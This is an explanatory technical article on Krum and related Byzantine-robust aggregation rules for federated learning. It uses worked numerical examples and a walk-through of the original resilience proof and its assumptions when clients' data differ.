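# Krum and other pairwise-distance aggregation rules: how they work and what they guarantee when clients' data differ

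## Training one model across many clients, some of them unreliable

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing it over. A central server sends the current model to these parties, called clients, which may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client uses its own data to compute an update, or proposed change to the model, and the server merges the updates into one step. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), at Google, named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Federated learning is also useful to hospitals, since privacy law often prevents them from sharing patient records.

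Merging the clients' updates is a weak point because the server never sees the data behind them, and some clients may send wrong updates, either on purpose or because of broken hardware. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, keeps the single update whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it, instead of averaging all the updates. According to Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, it was the first merging rule to come with a guarantee of resilience. But the guarantee assumed that all honest clients have the same kind of data, which is not true of phones and hospitals.

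### One round of training

Here a model is a list x of d numbers, called its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss is also a list of d numbers, the slope of the loss in each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples, which adds some noise.

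With n clients, round t goes as follows. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every client. Client i picks a random batch of its own data, computes the average gradient on that batch and returns the result, gᵢ. The server combines the n gradients and takes a step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here γ is the step size and F is the aggregation rule, which combines the n updates into one. In ordinary training F is the average, often weighted toward clients with more data. The server waits for every client before the next step. If a client sends nothing, Blanchard and colleagues have the server use a zero vector as that client's update.

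Practical systems usually let each client take many training steps before it reports back, because communication is slow. The server then averages the resulting models, a procedure that McMahan and colleagues call federated averaging. When each client takes one step on all its data, averaging the models and averaging the gradients give the same result. Most of the theory considers gradients.

In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026) ran such a system between hospitals in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague. The hospitals trained a model to predict, from a brain scan, a multiple sclerosis patient's score on a test of mental speed. In each round, the server picked two of the three hospitals' models and averaged them, weighting each by its hospital's sample size.

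### A client that may send anything

A Byzantine client is one that may send the server any vector at all. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them lie. It covers accidents as well as malice. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and bad communication channels among the causes. All other clients are called honest, meaning that they follow the procedure. The number of Byzantine clients a rule is set to tolerate is written f. The server does not know which clients are Byzantine, and no method can guarantee anything once they make up half of the total.

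Blanchard and colleagues assume powerful attackers. Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see what the honest clients are about to send, and can plan together, but they cannot compromise the server.

Against such an opponent averaging fails at once, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the server computes a weighted sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, with no weight equal to zero, and suppose client n is Byzantine. Let U be any vector that client n would like the server to end up with. It sends

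gₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)

and when the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, they cancel and leave U. Take three clients with equal weights and a single parameter. If the honest clients send 1 and 2 and the third wants the average to be −10, it sends −33. Reducing a client's weight does not help, since a client with a tenth of the weight simply sends a vector ten times as long.

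A client needs to know the honest updates to carry out the exact version of the attack. Without them, it can still drag the average in any direction by sending an enormous vector, though it cannot choose exactly where the average lands. Yin and colleagues point out that even a few Byzantine machines can do significant damage with moderate values, which are hard to detect, so the server cannot rely on spotting very large ones.

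The numbers n and f count clients, regardless of how much data each holds. A hospital with a hundred patients and one with ten thousand each add one to n, and either adds one to f if it becomes Byzantine. When a robust rule weights clients by the size of their data, the share of the data held by Byzantine clients matters instead, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (2026), a study of hospital data.

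### Why honest updates differ

The server can't simply take the vector that a majority of clients sent, because honest clients don't all send the same one. Their vectors differ for two reasons.

Clients' gradients differ partly by chance, because each client computes its gradient on a random batch of its data. They also differ because the clients hold different data, so a model that fits one client's data perfectly can still be wrong for another's. In the study by Denissen and colleagues, for example, Brussels contributed 96 patients, Greifswald 338 and Prague 916. Their patients had lived with the disease for an average of 15.5, 9.2 and 13.2 years, respectively. Their mean scores on the mental-speed test, which counts the symbols a patient converts to digits in 90 seconds, were 48.0, 51.7 and 58.9. Brussels used Philips scanners, while the other two used different models of Siemens scanner.

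To separate the two effects, write fᵢ(x) for client i's average loss over its entire data distribution, including examples it has yet to collect. The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) is the client's population gradient, the update it would send if it could average over that whole distribution. Sampling variance, σ², bounds how far the update it really sends strays from this ideal:

E‖gᵢ − ∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ² for every honest client i

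The bars denote ordinary Euclidean length, and E is the average over the random choice of batch. Heterogeneity, G², bounds how far the ideals themselves lie apart:

(1/h) · Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G²

The sum runs over the h honest clients, and ∇f(x) is the mean of their population gradients. Both bounds must hold at every x that training might visit.

As a simplified example, the three hospitals could leave out the brain scans and train a "model" that is one number x, a guess at the typical test score, with loss ½(x − z)² for a patient who scores z. The gradient for that patient is x − z, so a hospital's population gradient is x minus its mean score. The reported means, treated here as the true ones, average 52.9. The three hospitals are 4.9 below, 1.2 below and 6.0 above that average, and the mean of the squared gaps gives G² ≈ 20.5 for every x. Scores vary most within Greifswald, with a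 standard deviation of 15.3, so a batch of one patient gives σ² ≈ 234. A batch of ten gives 23.4, about the same as G². A batch of a hundred lowers σ² to 2.3 but leaves G² at 20.5.

Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not the differences between clients. This causes much of Krum's trouble when clients' data differ.

Papers define the two quantities slightly differently, which can cause confusion when comparing theorems. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use the definitions above but write ζ² for G². Blanchard and colleagues use σ² for the variance of a single coordinate, so their total variance is dσ², which is a million times σ² for a model with a million parameters. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure σ² for one example rather than a batch. They compute G² from the examples each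 client has stored, so G² is slightly above zero even when clients share the same underlying distribution, because their finite samples differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) treats the random draw of a client's dataset from its distribution separately from the random draw of a batch from that dataset.

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients when every example on every client is drawn independently from the same distribution. All clients then have the same population gradient, so G² is zero. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients' data are IID. This is easy to arrange in a data centre, where an engineer can shuffle the examples before distributing them to the machines, but nobody can shuffle patient records between Brussels and Prague.

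### Imitating clients that differ

Few researchers have data from real, separate clients such as hospitals, so most experiments split one public dataset into pieces and treat each piece as a client's data. The crudest way is to sort by label. McMahan and colleagues took MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, sorted it by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each client two shards, so most clients had only two of the ten digits. Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the same dataset and cut it into as many equal chunks as there were honest clients. With twenty honest clients, almost all of each client's images show the same digit. The Byzantine clients had access to all of the data.

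A gentler method draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that add up to one. A parameter α sets how uneven the mixes are. As α grows without limit, all clients get the same mix, and as it shrinks to zero, each client holds a single class. Uneven data can severely harm training even without an attacker. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) tests a wide range of α values. In its most uneven splits of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled images.

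Papers define α differently, so the same value can mean a different split. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by class proportions that sum to one, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies it by a vector of ones. With ten classes, α = 1 in the first convention is equivalent to α = 0.1 in the second. In the second convention, each class makes up a tenth of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points at α = 0.1, 9 points at α = 1 and 3 points at α = 10. The verbal labels also vary. Allouah and colleagues call 0.1 extreme, 1 moderate and 10 low, while the LoRA paper calls 0.5 severe.

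Both methods vary only which classes a client sees, but real clients differ in other ways. Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022), in *FLamby*, give the example of tissue slides in cancer research, which hospitals stain, store and scan differently, and where some sources of difference may be unknown. They assembled seven medical datasets that keep their natural divisions by hospital, region or scanner. They found that slide colours differed strongly between two Dutch hospitals, while the brightness of CT scans barely changed between scanner manufacturers. *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* relies on a Dirichlet split of one public dataset, and lists scanner vendor, magnetic field strength and imaging protocol among the things such a split fails to reproduce. A good result on a Dirichlet split is therefore decent evidence that a method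 works for clients with unbalanced classes, but weaker evidence that it works across hospitals.

### What the server cannot tell apart

In the example of estimating the typical test score, if x is 52.9, the average of the three hospitals' means, then with large batches the server receives roughly +4.9 from Brussels, +1.2 from Greifswald and −6.0 from Prague. Prague's number stands out, but it would be the same whether its patients really do score higher or someone has taken over its computer to push the estimate up.

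The basic difficulty with differing data, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, is that an unusual update may be an attack, which the server should discard, or valuable information from an honest client with unusual data. Here the client with the unusual update holds 2,424 of the 3,276 scans, so a server that discards that update loses about three quarters of the data. Observing the clients for longer would average away the sampling noise, but a client with unusual patients would still look unusual. Blanchard and colleagues listed bias in the way data are spread across machines as one practical cause of Byzantine failures. That is reasonable in a data centre, where all machines are supposed to have the same data, but among hospitals it would mean treating an honest client as faulty.

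A robust aggregation rule is a choice of F that keeps the server's step close to the honest clients' average even when up to f of the inputs are arbitrary. Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack but learns nothing, so the definition must require closeness. Each round is then the statistical problem of estimating a mean from a sample that an opponent has partly corrupted.

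Krum has several alternatives. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter among the n updates. The trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues also analyse, drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) brought the geometric median to this setting. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and a distant update shifts it much less than it shifts the ordinary average, which minimises the total squared distance. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, pulls in any update that lies further from the guess than a set radius, and then averages.

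None of these rules avoids the Prague problem. In the example, the median of the three numbers is Greifswald's, so training on the median settles at 51.7 instead of 52.9, even with no attacker present. An error of 1.2 points may be acceptable in exchange for protection. The rules differ in how large the error can become and how it depends on G², σ², n and f.

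## How Krum scores and selects updates

Krum selects one of the clients' updates and returns it unchanged. Most of its design is meant to avoid the failure of a simpler rule, which selects the update closest to all the others.

### Why the update closest to all the others is unsafe

For each update, the naive rule adds up the squared distances to all the other updates. It then picks the update with the smallest total. Write ḡ for the plain average of all n updates. Then

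Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = n‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² + Σⱼ ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖²

The last term is the same for every i, so the naive rule picks the update nearest the plain average. A single Byzantine client can move that average anywhere it likes.

One attacker gains little from this. If it sends a vector far from the rest, the average moves only 1/n of the way toward it, so the attacker ends up much further from the average than the honest clients are. With two attackers, one can drag the average to a chosen point while the other sends that point as its update. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two Byzantine clients want the server to use −10. One sends −10 and the other sends −65, which makes the average −10. The squared distances from −10 to the other six updates add up to about 3,630, while the same total for every honest update is more than 4,400, so the server picks −10.

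The −65 causes damage because every total includes it. One remedy is to look for a tight group of n−f updates and ignore the rest. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes one such rule, minimum-diameter averaging. It checks every possible group of n−f updates and averages the group whose two most distant members are closest together. With 100 clients and f = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. Krum checks only n groups, one around each update.

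### The rule and a worked example

Blanchard and colleagues named Krum after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server first computes the squared distance between every pair of updates. Then, for each update, it adds up the n−f−2 smallest distances to other updates, which gives the Krum score:

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n−f−2 other updates gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

The server takes its training step with the lowest-scoring update. If several tie, it uses the one from the lowest-numbered client. Guerraoui and colleagues average the distances instead of summing them, which selects the same update because every score has the same number of terms.

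In the attack above, n = 7 and f = 2, so each score is based on an update's three nearest neighbours. The update −10 scores about 356 because its nearest neighbours are honest updates about 11 units away. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, so the server uses one of them.

Suppose seven clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 10, with f = 1, and only the last client is Byzantine. Each score covers the 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours.

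| Update | Squared distances to the four nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 73.96, 77.44, 79.21, 81.00 | 311.61 |

Krum returns 1.0. The honest clients' average is 1.07, while the plain average of all seven updates is 2.34. An attacker has more influence if it sends a less extreme value. If it sends 1.2 instead of 10, 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.07, so the server uses a different honest update.

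### Where n−f−2 and n ≥ 2f+3 come from

A score can safely cover at most n−f−1 neighbours, because an honest update is only guaranteed to have that many other honest updates. If the score covered more, it might have to include Byzantine updates, and an attacker could then inflate honest updates' scores without limit.

Krum uses n−f−2 neighbours, one fewer than the number of other honest updates each honest update has. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, explain the smaller number as a safety measure. It leaves at least one honest update outside an honest client's neighbourhood, so every neighbour, even a Byzantine one, is at least as close as that update. But this margin is not strictly necessary, because with n−f−1 neighbours, any Byzantine update in the neighbourhood pushes an honest one out, and the same bound applies.

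The condition n ≥ 2f+3 ensures that every score includes the distance to at least one honest update. Each score covers n−f−2 neighbours, of which at most f are Byzantine, so at least n−2f−2 are honest, and the condition makes that number at least one. If scores covered only f−1 neighbours, the f Byzantine clients could all send the same vector. Each would then have f−1 neighbours at distance zero and a score of zero, so Krum would select one of them. Crashed clients can also produce identical vectors, since the server records a zero vector for each. The original proof also divides by n−2f−2, so it fails if that number is zero. The condition allows two attackers among seven clients, or 48 among a hundred.

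The server can still compute the scores with fewer clients, as long as n ≥ f+3, so that each update has at least one neighbour to count. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used Krum with f = 1 to train a model that predicts engine failures across four simulated fleet operators. They point out that the guarantee needs at least five clients. With four, each score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so Krum always returns a member of the closest pair. If two attackers sent identical vectors, Krum would therefore select their vector.

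Krum nevertheless withstood two attackers in the experiments. Each attacker multiplied its own update by −10, which made the distance between their updates ten times as large. This is decent evidence that Krum resists attackers who do not coordinate their updates, but little evidence about attackers who do.

The server must also choose f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call f a contract between the system's designer and its user, who must keep the number of Byzantine clients at or below f. A larger f allows for more attackers but bases each score on fewer neighbours.

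### Cost

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of updates, and computing the distance for each pair takes time proportional to d, so computing them all takes O(n²d) time. Sorting each update's distances adds O(n² log n), which is negligible for a model of realistic size.

Krum's running time is linear in d, the number of model parameters. In *Brief Announcement*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with approximate agreement, an older family of methods that lets machines settle on nearby vectors even when some of them send false values. Those methods take O(nᵈ) time, which is impractical even for a model with a hundred parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar point about fraud-detection tools based on principal component analysis, whose running time usually grows at least as fast as d².

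Krum still takes much more computation than averaging. With 100 clients and a billion parameters, computing the distances between all 4,950 pairs takes about 15 trillion arithmetic operations per round, roughly 150 times as many as averaging. A modern graphics processor can do that in seconds. Memory may be the bigger problem. To average, the server can add each update to a running total as it arrives, but for Krum it has to keep the updates so it can compare them with one another. At four bytes per parameter, 100 updates take up 400 GB.

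The number of distances grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, so a round with 10,000 phones would involve about 50 million pairs. Servers usually sample a small share of the phones in each round, which keeps n small, but a sample may by chance contain more than f attackers.

Software can calculate the distances more efficiently by computing them together. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, from an open-source library for federated learning, uses a matrix product. Because ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ‖gᵢ‖² + ‖gⱼ‖² − 2gᵢ·gⱼ, the server can get every distance from one table of inner products.

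### The price of keeping one update

Averaging reduces sampling noise. If n honest clients have the same population gradient and independent sampling noise with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n. Krum uses one client's update, so it keeps most of σ². In the earlier test-score example, σ² was 23.4 for a batch of ten patients, so the average over 100 such clients would have a variance of 0.23.

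In one dimension, Krum does somewhat better than choosing an update at random, because the update with the lowest score tends to be near the middle. This advantage mostly disappears in large models. When independent noise is spread over millions of parameters, nearly all honest updates lie at about the same distance from their centre, so Krum has no central update to select.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure how much keeping only one update slows training by dividing the number of steps that averaging needs by the number that Krum needs, in a system with no attackers. They find that this ratio can be as low as 1/n. They argue that a robust rule should come close to (n−f)/n, the ratio for a rule that uses all the honest updates. Keeping one update has another drawback when clients' data differ, because the whole step then reflects a single client's data.

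### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates to recover some of the noise reduction lost by selecting only one. Blanchard and colleagues described two versions in 2017. In the version from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has m winners to average. Each run needs at least 2f+3 updates, which limits m.

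In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, the server computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. The 2022 survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* describes Multi-Krum this way, as do El-Mhamdi and colleagues. People generally use this version.

The one-pass and iterated versions can give different results, because removing an update changes the neighbourhoods of those that remain. In the worked example with m = 3, the one-pass version averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and returns 1.0. The iterated version also picks 1.0 first. In the second run, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 tie, and 0.9 is chosen if the clients are numbered in the order listed. The third run picks 1.2, and the average of the three picks is 1.03.

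With m = 1, Multi-Krum is the same as Krum, and with m = n it is the plain average. The NeurIPS experiment used m = n−f. In the worked example, this setting drops only the 10 and returns the honest average, 1.07. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use m = n−f−2, which gives 1.05 in the same example. One reviewer, in the reviews NeurIPS published, calls m = n−f "a strongly omniscient choice" because the server does not know how many attackers there are, and asks to see other values. The same complaint applies to Krum, which needs f to compute its scores.

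A large m also makes it easier for a careful attacker's update to get into the average. If the Byzantine client sends 1.2 instead of 10, Multi-Krum with m = 6 keeps that update and drops the honest 1.4, which has the highest score. The resulting average of 1.03 has a small error, but the server has discarded an honest client with unusual data and kept an attacker.

Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and that some comparisons of robust rules leave Krum out. Proofs for Multi-Krum took longer to develop. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved a guarantee in 2019 for clients with identical data, and bounds that allow clients' data to differ came later.

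### A variant with one more neighbour

Much of the later theory concerns slightly different rules. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) defines Krum\* and Multi-Krum\*, in which the server scores each update using its distances to the n−f nearest updates. These include the update itself, at distance zero, so the score covers n−f−1 others, one more than in the original rules.

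Bareilles and colleagues also use n−f points, including the update itself. This counts one more neighbour than the 2017 rule, which uses only n−f−2 others, so the two rules can select different updates, although Bareilles and colleagues remark that they are the same. In the worked example, their variant adds a fifth neighbour to each score. The score for update 1.0 rises from 0.10 to 0.26, because its fifth neighbour is 1.4, while the score for update 1.1 rises from 0.15 to 0.24, so the variant returns 1.1 instead of 1.0.

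The variant needs only n > 2f, so seven clients can tolerate three attackers instead of two. With f = 3, each score covers three other updates, and an attacker has at most two accomplices, so the attacker's own score must include at least one honest update. The extra neighbour matters most in small groups, such as a handful of hospitals, and will seldom change the outcome among hundreds of clients. A bound for the variant does not automatically apply to software that uses the original count, such as Flower, whose code sums over n−f−2 neighbours.

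### Bulyan

Krum scores updates only by the total distance between them, so it can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose two honest updates to a model with a million parameters differ by about 0.01 in each parameter. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can copy one of these updates and change a single parameter by 10, a thousand times the usual difference, and the result will be no further from the copied update than the other honest update is. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this weakness and proposes a rule called Bulyan to limit it.

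Bulyan has two stages. First, the server runs Krum repeatedly, as in the iterated version of Multi-Krum, until it has selected n−2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n−4f values nearest to that median. An update with one extreme value may pass the first stage, but the second stage will usually drop that value. The server can reuse the distances from the first Krum run, so the running time remains O(n²d).

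Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f+3, so with 100 clients it tolerates up to 24 attackers, compared with 48 for Krum. Later papers, including those by El-Mhamdi and colleagues and by Guerraoui and colleagues, select n−2f−2 updates and average n−4f−2 values. Selecting n−2f−2 updates leaves 2f+3 for the last Krum run, which is the minimum Krum needs. The original count of n−2f would leave only 2f+1. With f = 1, that is three updates, and Krum's score would have no neighbour distances to sum.

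Seven clients is the minimum for Bulyan with f = 1. Under the later counts, the server selects 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2 in the worked example, takes their median and keeps the one value nearest to it, which gives 1.0 again. Averaging so few values brings back Krum's problem with noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose Multi-Bulyan, which uses Multi-Krum's averages in the second stage instead of single updates. They prove that, without attackers, it is about (n−2f)/n times as fast as plain averaging.

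## The original proof, for clients with identical data

Krum can select an attacker's update, so any guarantee has to cover that case. Blanchard and colleagues proved one in 2017 for Krum's expected output, meaning its average over the random draws of data. Whichever client Krum selects, this average is close enough to the true gradient for training to make progress, provided the honest updates aren't too noisy.

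The proof assumes IID data, so each honest update gᵢ is a shared population gradient g plus independent noise. The noise has variance σ², which means E‖gᵢ − g‖² = σ².

### The definition of resilience

Blanchard and colleagues call an aggregation rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α from 0 up to but not including 90 degrees, if its output meets two conditions no matter what the f Byzantine clients send:

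(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a weighted sum of products of the honest updates' moments, where the orders of the moments in each product add up to r.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. Condition (i) therefore means that a small enough step against the expected output lowers the loss. The moments in condition (ii) are averages of powers of an update's length. This condition prevents rare, enormous outputs from undoing that progress. Plain averaging meets neither condition, because one attacker can set the output to any vector.

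If the expected output lies within a distance r of g, and r is less than ‖g‖, then the expected output points at most an angle α away from g, where sin α = r/‖g‖, and condition (i) follows. Condition (i) alone does not guarantee that the expected output is within r of g or within α of its direction. If g = (1, 0) and α is 30 degrees, condition (i) only requires the first coordinate of the expected output to be at least 0.5, so the vector (0.5, 5) passes although it points 84 degrees away from g. The proof for Krum establishes the stronger property that the expected output lies within r of g.

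Both conditions concern averages, so individual steps can still be badly wrong. A rule that returned 6g in half of all rounds and −4g in the other half would have expected output g and so satisfy condition (i). Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, give a positive inner product with the true gradient as an example of a limited guarantee.

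### The result and its price

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if n > 2f + 2 and

η(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖

where the factor η is

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n−f−2) + f²(n−f−1) ] / (n−2f−2) ) )

The angle α satisfies sin α = η(n, f) · σ / ‖g‖, so it shrinks as the noise falls relative to the gradient.

With 20 clients and f = 4, the fraction inside the formula is (4·14 + 16·15)/10 = 29.6, so η = √(2 · 45.6) ≈ 9.5. The proof requires the gradient to be more than about 9.5 times as long as the typical noise in an honest update. If it is 19 times as long, α is about 30 degrees.

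Clients can reduce the noise with larger batches, because a batch of b examples divides σ² by b. The last column of the table gives the batch size each client needs if the noise in a single example has the same norm as the gradient.

| Clients n | Tolerated f | η(n, f) | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | about 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 9.5 | about 90 |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | about 810 |
| 100 | 4 | 15.3 | about 230 |
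| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | about 1,300 |
| 100 | 48 | 346 | about 120,000 |

According to Blanchard and colleagues, η grows like √n if f stays fixed and like n if f grows in proportion to n. The second rate holds only if f stays below n/2 by at least a fixed fraction of n. At the largest f that Krum allows, the denominator n−2f−2 shrinks to 1 or 2 and η grows faster than n, which explains the jump in the last row.

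The condition is demanding even for a simple problem. Suppose 20 hospitals all draw their patients from Greifswald's population, with a mean test score of 51.7 and a standard deviation of 15.3, and train a one-number model that guesses the typical score. The gradient is the guess minus 51.7. With batches of ten patients, σ is 4.8, so η·σ is 46. If training starts from a guess of 0, the guarantee holds only until the guess reaches about 5.5. With batches of a thousand, it holds until about 47. Training may well keep improving the guess after that, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

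### How the proof works

The aim is to bound the distance between Krum's expected output and g. Krum's score contains no direct information about g, only distances between updates. The proof therefore compares the selected update with its honest neighbours, meaning the honest clients' updates among the n−f−2 that its score covers. There are at least n−2f−2 of these, and a stands for their average. The first line of the proof is

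‖E[Krum] − g‖² ≤ ‖E[Krum − a]‖²

and its justification is that every honest update has mean g. This line contains a mistake, which comes up again below. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the right-hand side is at most E‖Krum − a‖². The proof then splits this quantity according to which client wins.

If an honest client i wins, the squared distance from its update to a is at most the average squared distance to its honest neighbours. The expected squared distance between two independent updates with the same mean is 2σ², and a client's nearest neighbours are closer than that on average. The expected squared distance to a is therefore at most 2σ² for any particular honest client. But which client wins depends on the random draws, so the proof adds up the bound for every honest client, which gives (n−f) · 2σ².

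The harder case is a Byzantine winner, whose update B can be any vector and can depend on what the honest clients sent. The proof uses the only known fact about B, that its score is no higher than any honest client's. The squared distance from B to a is at most B's score divided by its number of honest neighbours, and therefore at most s(i)/(n−2f−2) for any honest client i.

The honest client's score may include distances to Byzantine updates. But the score leaves out at least one honest update, and every update it counts is at least as close as that one. So any distance to a Byzantine update in the score is no larger than some distance between two honest updates. Krum can therefore select an attacker's update only if it is about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

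Which honest update is left out again depends on the draws, so the proof sums the bound over all n−f−1 other honest clients. Up to f Byzantine neighbours then contribute f(n−f−1) · 2σ² to the bound on the score, and the honest neighbours contribute at most (n−f−2) · 2σ². Dividing by n−2f−2, and multiplying by f because any of the f Byzantine clients might be selected, gives the remaining part of η².

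With n = 20 and f = 4, the honest case contributes 32σ². Each potential Byzantine winner contributes 14.8σ², or 59.2σ² for all four. The total is 91.2σ², whose square root is 9.5σ.

Much of this total comes from the summation in the proof. With no attackers the formula reduces to η = √(2n), so the guarantee weakens as the number of honest clients grows from 20 to 100, even though extra honest clients don't harm Krum. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether η could be smaller. Allouah and colleagues later gave a bound that holds for every possible set of updates, with a constant that doesn't grow with the number of clients if f is a fixed share of them below half.

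Condition (ii) is easier to prove. If an honest client wins, the proof again sums over all possible honest winners, whose updates have the same distribution. If an attacker wins, its update is close to some honest updates, so its length is at most a constant times the sum of the honest updates' lengths.

### From one step to a whole training run

Resilience describes a single round. Blanchard and colleagues also proved that, over the whole run, the gradient at the current model converges to zero with probability one. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and never negative, and that the step sizes γₜ have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with γₜ = 1/t. It also limits the moments of the honest updates and requires the gradient to point roughly outward far from the origin, so that each step moves the model back toward it.

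In each round, condition (i) makes the expected loss fall by at least about γₜ(1 − sin α)‖g‖². The randomness of the step may raise the loss by a term proportional to γₜ², which condition (ii) bounds. These increases have a finite sum because the squared step sizes do. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the decreases must also have a finite sum. But the step sizes themselves sum to infinity, so the gradient must shrink toward zero.

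The part of the proof that keeps the model within a bounded region uses the angle between Krum's expected output and the gradient. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the analysis rests only on (α, f)-resilience, but condition (i) of that definition doesn't limit the angle, as the vector (0.5, 5) showed. The theorem still holds for Krum, because the proof for a single round places Krum's expected output in a ball around the gradient, which limits the angle, but it doesn't automatically extend to every rule that meets the definition.

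There is a bigger catch in one further assumption, that a single α below 90 degrees satisfies

η(n, f) · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ · sin α for every x

where σ(x) is the noise at model x. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the noise would have to be zero there as well. That can happen when a model fits every example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero. It can't happen in the test-score problem, where patients' scores differ whatever the guess.

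Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a looser reading, in which training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η·σ. That reading is the real content of the theorem, but the proof doesn't cover it, because the proof needs its assumption to hold inside that region too. In the test-score problem with batches of ten, the region would contain every guess from about 5.5 to 98. A small gradient also doesn't imply a good model, because the gradient is zero at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions.

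Guerraoui and colleagues proved a version that allows for noise near a minimum by requiring the noise condition only where the gradient is longer than some floor φ. Over T steps, with step t of size 1/√t, the smallest expected squared gradient length is at most φ² or a term that shrinks like (ln T)/√T, whichever is larger. This guarantee covers the best model reached during training, which may not be the last one.

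### When the noise is too large

A successful training run eventually stops meeting the noise condition, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise usually levels off. Each time the gradient becomes ten times shorter, the clients need batches a hundred times larger to keep meeting the condition.

The condition fails earlier when batches are small. With 20 clients, f = 4 and batches of three examples, the gradient has to be at least 5.5 times as long as the noise in a single example. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the NeurIPS version, reports experiments in which honest clients used batches of three. In the reviews that NeurIPS published, a reviewer asked why. Karimireddy and colleagues note that robust rules can do badly with a batch size of one even when all clients have the same data, and that larger batches easily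 solve the problem.

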